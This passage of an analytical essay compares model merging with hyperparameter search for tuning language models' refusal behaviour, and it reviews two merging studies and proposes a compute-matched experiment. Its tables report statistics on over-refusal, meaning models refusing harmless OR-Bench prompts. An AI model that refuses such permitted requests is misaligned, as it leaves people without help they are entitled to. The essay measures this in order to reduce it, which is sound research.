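Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) did test for over-refusal in a second paper, *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They sorted ten sets of preference data into five groups by what the labels measured, such as honesty alone or helpfulness and harmlessness together. For both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, they used DPO to train one parent on each group, then merged the five parents with thirteen methods, including their own, RESM. For comparison, they also used DPO to train single models on three mixtures drawn from all the data. The best mixture used a method called Hummer to leave out data whose objectives conflict.

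Their overall score averages the percentage improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the starting model. These are some of the results for Llama 3. The first two columns of figures are the two parts of the harmlessness score.

| Model | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts answered | Overall improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.2% | 27.0% | – |
| Helpfulness-and-harmlessness parent | 90.3% | 58.9% | 9.7% |
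| Best data mixture | 92.1% | 50.1% | 10.2% |
| Plain weight average | 91.7% | 41.5% | 7.4% |
| Rewarded soup | 90.9% | 50.1% | 9.6% |
| TSVM | 89.4% | 67.8% | 13.0% |
| RESM | 89.9% | 69.3% | 15.0% |

TSVM and RESM break each layer's weight changes into components and keep the parents' components from overlapping before adding them. RESM also adjusts how much each parent contributes to each layer. Both had higher overall scores than the best mixture, but only four of the thirteen merging methods did on Llama 3, and only four did on Mistral. On Mistral, RESM improved the overall score by 3.4% and the best mixture improved it by 1.5%. On Llama 3, eight of the thirteen methods scored below the helpfulness-and-harmlessness parent.

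The overall score also makes RESM's lead over the mixture look more one-sided than it is. RESM's answer rate on the harmless prompts, from OR-Bench's hard set, was 19 points higher, but it gave unsafe answers to 10.1% of the harmful prompts, compared with 7.9% for the mixture. A developer who capped unsafe answers at 8% would have to choose the mixture. The two simplest merges, the plain average and the rewarded soup, were no better than the mixture on either measure.

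Merging again received generous tuning. Yang and colleagues selected each of the five parents from eight combinations of learning rate and DPO penalty, which makes 40 training runs if they tried every combination for every parent. For the simplest mixture, they tried three ratios of helpfulness data to the rest. It is unclear whether they tuned the other settings of the mixture runs as thoroughly as those of the parents.

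In another of the paper's experiments, ordinary training beat the RESM merge in the table on both refusal measures. The researchers trained Llama 3 on the helpfulness-and-honesty data and then on the helpfulness-and-harmlessness data. The resulting model gave safe answers to 90.6% of harmful prompts and answered 78.0% of harmless ones. It scored lower than the merge on honesty (52.2 against 58.2) and slightly lower on helpfulness. But a developer who cared only about refusal would have preferred it, and it took two training stages, while the merge required five parent models.

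### Merging existing checkpoints

Many developers would like to merge models that already exist so that they don't have to train any themselves. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* tested this with twelve public checkpoints for each of four base models. For each base, the researchers merged 15 random subsets of two, four, six, eight and ten checkpoints, and then all twelve.

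With all twelve checkpoints, task arithmetic raised average benchmark accuracy 1.02 points above the base model's, while TIES and Model Stock, a rule that stays close to the base, raised it by only 0.13. TSV-Merge, which came second to RESM in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, fell 2.36 points below the base. Those experiments merged five models that one team had trained from one recipe, whereas the twelve checkpoints here came from many developers. A rule's success with one set of parent models evidently doesn't reliably predict how it will do with another.

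Merging pairs is closer to merging two opposed parents, and even task arithmetic did no better than the base on pairs. It beat the base in 49% of those merges, with an average difference of −0.02 points.

The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that task arithmetic also beats every individual checkpoint. On Llama-3.1-8B, 13% of merged pairs beat the best checkpoint, and no merge of four or more checkpoints did. Across all four base models, 52% of pairs beat the best checkpoint, by an average of 0.08 points. Even that result is doubtful, because the same table lists 75% of the individual Qwen3-4B checkpoints as beating the best one, which is impossible.

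The researchers also chose the settings for each merge rule on the same benchmarks they used for the final scores, which should have favored merging. The study is evidence that a merge does not automatically beat its parents. However, it did not compare merging with further training or hyperparameter search, and its checkpoints were not designed to have opposite biases.

### A fair test

None of these studies tests merging and searching on a behavioral target with the same resources for each. Such a test would have to meet three conditions.

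Merging and hyperparameter search should get the same amount of training compute. If a developer trains three permissive parents before finding one on the right side of the target, all three count toward the compute used for merging. Both methods should also get the same number of evaluations, and the search can use some of its evaluations on earlier checkpoints saved during each run. The selected models should then be tested on prompts that weren't used to select them.

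The merge of opposed parents should then be compared with three controls. The best single run from the search shows whether merging was worth doing. A merge of two runs that both aimed at the target shows whether opposite biases added anything beyond ordinary averaging. A single run with settings halfway between the parents' shows whether averaging weights worked better than averaging settings. In the walking experiment, the run at the halfway setting slightly beat the merges, and AILS-NTUA won the unlearning competition without merging.

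Suppose each training run takes 40 GPU-hours and each evaluation takes 0.15, about what Jeong and colleagues needed for a 9-billion-parameter model. Each method gets four runs and twelve evaluations. Sharing runs between the methods reduces the total to seven:

| Run | Settings | Search | Merge of opposed parents | Merge of tuned runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very cautious | yes | yes | yes |
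| 2 | Very permissive | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | Halfway between runs 1 and 2 | yes | – | yes |
| 4 | Adjusted after seeing run 3 | yes | – | – |
| 5 | Mildly cautious | – | yes | – |
| 6 | Mildly permissive | – | yes | – |
| 7 | Run 3's settings, adjusted if needed, with new data order | – | – | yes |

The search can use its twelve evaluations on three saved checkpoints from each run, and each merging method can use its twelve on its four runs and eight merges. All three methods use the same selection rule, such as the lowest over-refusal among models with at most 2% harmful compliance, and each submits one model to the final test. Run 3 is also tested, whether or not the search selected it.

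Training takes 7 × 40 = 280 GPU-hours. The 36 evaluations add 5.4, and final tests of four models with four times as many prompts add 2.4, bringing the total to about 288. Training runs vary by chance, so the researchers should repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds. Five repetitions would take about 1,440 GPU-hours, nearly all of it for training.

The final test should use the same prompts for every model. If two models disagree on 3% of 2,000 harmless prompts, the standard error of the difference between their over-refusal rates is about 0.39 percentage points, small enough to detect a difference of one point. Each model's general ability should also be tested.

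If the two kinds of merge do equally well and both beat the search, the gain comes from averaging, not from opposite biases. If only the merge of opposed parents beats the search, the next step is a denser sweep of sixteen more runs between the settings of runs 1 and 2, which would take 640 GPU-hours. If one of these runs matches the merge, the original search missed a good setting. If none does, that is evidence that changing this setting cannot match the merge under this training procedure, although different data might.

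If merging and searching reach the same point, only their compute is left to compare. Suppose the first two parents are good enough, and the developer evaluates both of them and four merges. That takes 2 × 40 + 6 × 0.15 = 80.9 GPU-hours. A search that succeeds on its third run takes 120.5 GPU-hours, so merging saves a third. If the search needs five runs, merging saves 60%.

Merging saves less when training takes little compute. If each run takes one GPU-hour, merging uses 2.9 GPU-hours and the three-run search uses 3.45, a saving of 16%. The saving disappears if the first pair fails, because merging with a third parent takes as much training compute as the three-run search, before counting the extra evaluations.
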